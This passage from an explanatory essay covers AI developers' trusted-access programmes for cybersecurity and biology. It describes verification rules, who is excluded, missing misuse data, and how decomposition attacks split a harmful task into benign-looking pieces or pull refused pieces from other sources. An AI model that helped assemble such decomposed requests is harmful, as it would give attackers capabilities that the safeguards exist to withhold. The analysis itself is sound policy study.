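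Authorization reduces the number of legitimate users who lose help. In the example with four pieces, suppose 90 of the 100 legitimate users who want the chosen piece can prove they need it for their work. The service answers them and refuses 90% of the requests from everyone else. It now turns away 9 legitimate users instead of 90, and attack success is still 10%.

That calculation holds only if attackers stay out of the approved group. If one in five attackers got approval or took over an approved account, attack success would rise to 28%.

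Controlled tools limit how customers can use an answer. A service can run code in an isolated environment, allow it to act only on systems that the customer owns, or return a finished report instead of the code used to produce it, which leaves attackers with less to combine. But many customers want the code itself, and programmers have little use for a function they can't run outside the service.

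### Trusted access in late 2026

Developers now carry out some of these checks through trusted-access programmes, which relax the safeguards for vetted users. The largest programmes cover cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) justifies this approach by arguing that powerful tools should reach defenders widely, but that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

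Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two. The work they cover includes penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Level | Who can apply | Typical work | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware | No default limit on users |
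| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Penetration testing, developing exploits | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | 25 users, reviewed in depth with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware | Standard safeguards stay on for the newest models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Separate approval for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

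Applicants must prove their identity. Individuals applying to Anthropic need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. For the two higher levels, organizations must also confirm that they use phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks. OpenAI requires individuals to be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the identity check includes know-your-customer screening, the kind banks use.

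Some of the rules closely match the gaps in the theory. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can connect requests over time and investigate misuse. Security keys make it harder for an outsider to take over an approved account. Both companies restrict the programmes to a customer's own internal work unless they approve another use. An approved company that resold its access would look like one trusted customer while an unknown number of people received the answers.

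Anthropic allows some work for outside clients after a separate review. In one arrangement, the approved company's staff use Claude to do the security work and review the finished results before giving them to the client, who never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. This form of controlled release leaves a person responsible for where the answers go.

### Who is left out

The programmes exclude many people who have good reasons to ask. Anthropic's is not open to users on its free plan, and individuals can get only the lowest level of access, even if they are experienced researchers who test systems professionally. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running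 AI models, can join only with a data-retention exemption, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

OpenAI does not take individual applications for Daybreak Red, and only organizations with that approval get fewer refusals from its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent researcher with Daybreak Blue therefore gets the standard safeguards on those models. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. These restrictions may keep out some attackers, but they can also affect defenders who work in those jurisdictions.

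Anthropic warns that approved members of its programme may still find permitted security work blocked. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a hospital's security team could get approval to analyse malware while its biologists still faced the usual biology restrictions.

Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a programme for vetted organizations, which must explain who they are and what they plan to do. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another, limited to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A graduate student with a legitimate question but no institutional agreement would have to accept those safeguards.

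### Whether the programmes reduce misuse

Neither company's description of its cybersecurity programme reports a measured effect on misuse. The figures they have announced are for spending. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits for open-source security. There is some evidence of what vetted users could do with fewer restrictions. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks (Fortune, 2026). This supports giving defenders access, but it does not show how many attacks the checks prevented.

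Better evidence would include how many approved accounts were misused, how often attackers obtained approval or stole someone else's access, and how many legitimate users never applied or were turned down. Independent researchers would need access to records as well as to the models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* separates access for outside evaluators, who test whether models are safe, from access for cyber defenders. Joining a defenders' programme would not by itself let anyone check whether it works.

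The programmes also do little to stop decomposition when every request passes the ordinary safeguards, because they decide who may get help that those safeguards would otherwise block. Anthropic tells users that they do not need approval for everyday secure development, and a well-chosen piece of a harmful program looks like that kind of work. An attacker who asks only for such pieces has no reason to apply.

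To stop that attacker, a service would have to choose a piece of the task that the attacker needs and refuse it to anyone without approval. This could work for a piece that only a few specialists need, since most of them could apply for approval. But if 50,000 programmers wanted it, the service would have to check tens of thousands of identities to protect one piece of one task, and the attacker might still find a way to do without it.

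### Beyond one company's records

Even a service that knew every customer and watched every request could not see what those customers asked another company. The formula $\max(0, 1-B/D)$ assumes that the attacker has no other source for the pieces. In the four-piece example, if an attacker who is refused the chosen piece has a 50% chance of finding it elsewhere, attack success rises from 10% to 55%, while the service still turns away 90 legitimate users.

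Other sources are unlikely to disappear. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that researchers expect Chinese AI developers and government-backed hacking groups to keep similar tools. If only one company restricts a piece, its legitimate customers lose help, while attackers may be delayed only until they switch to another source.

Companies could see more of an attacker's requests by sharing information about suspicious accounts. They would have to agree on how to match customers without sharing private conversations, and someone wrongly suspected by one company could come under suspicion at others. Sharing would also miss requests to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. If an attacker gets one of the pieces this way, no company receives the request.
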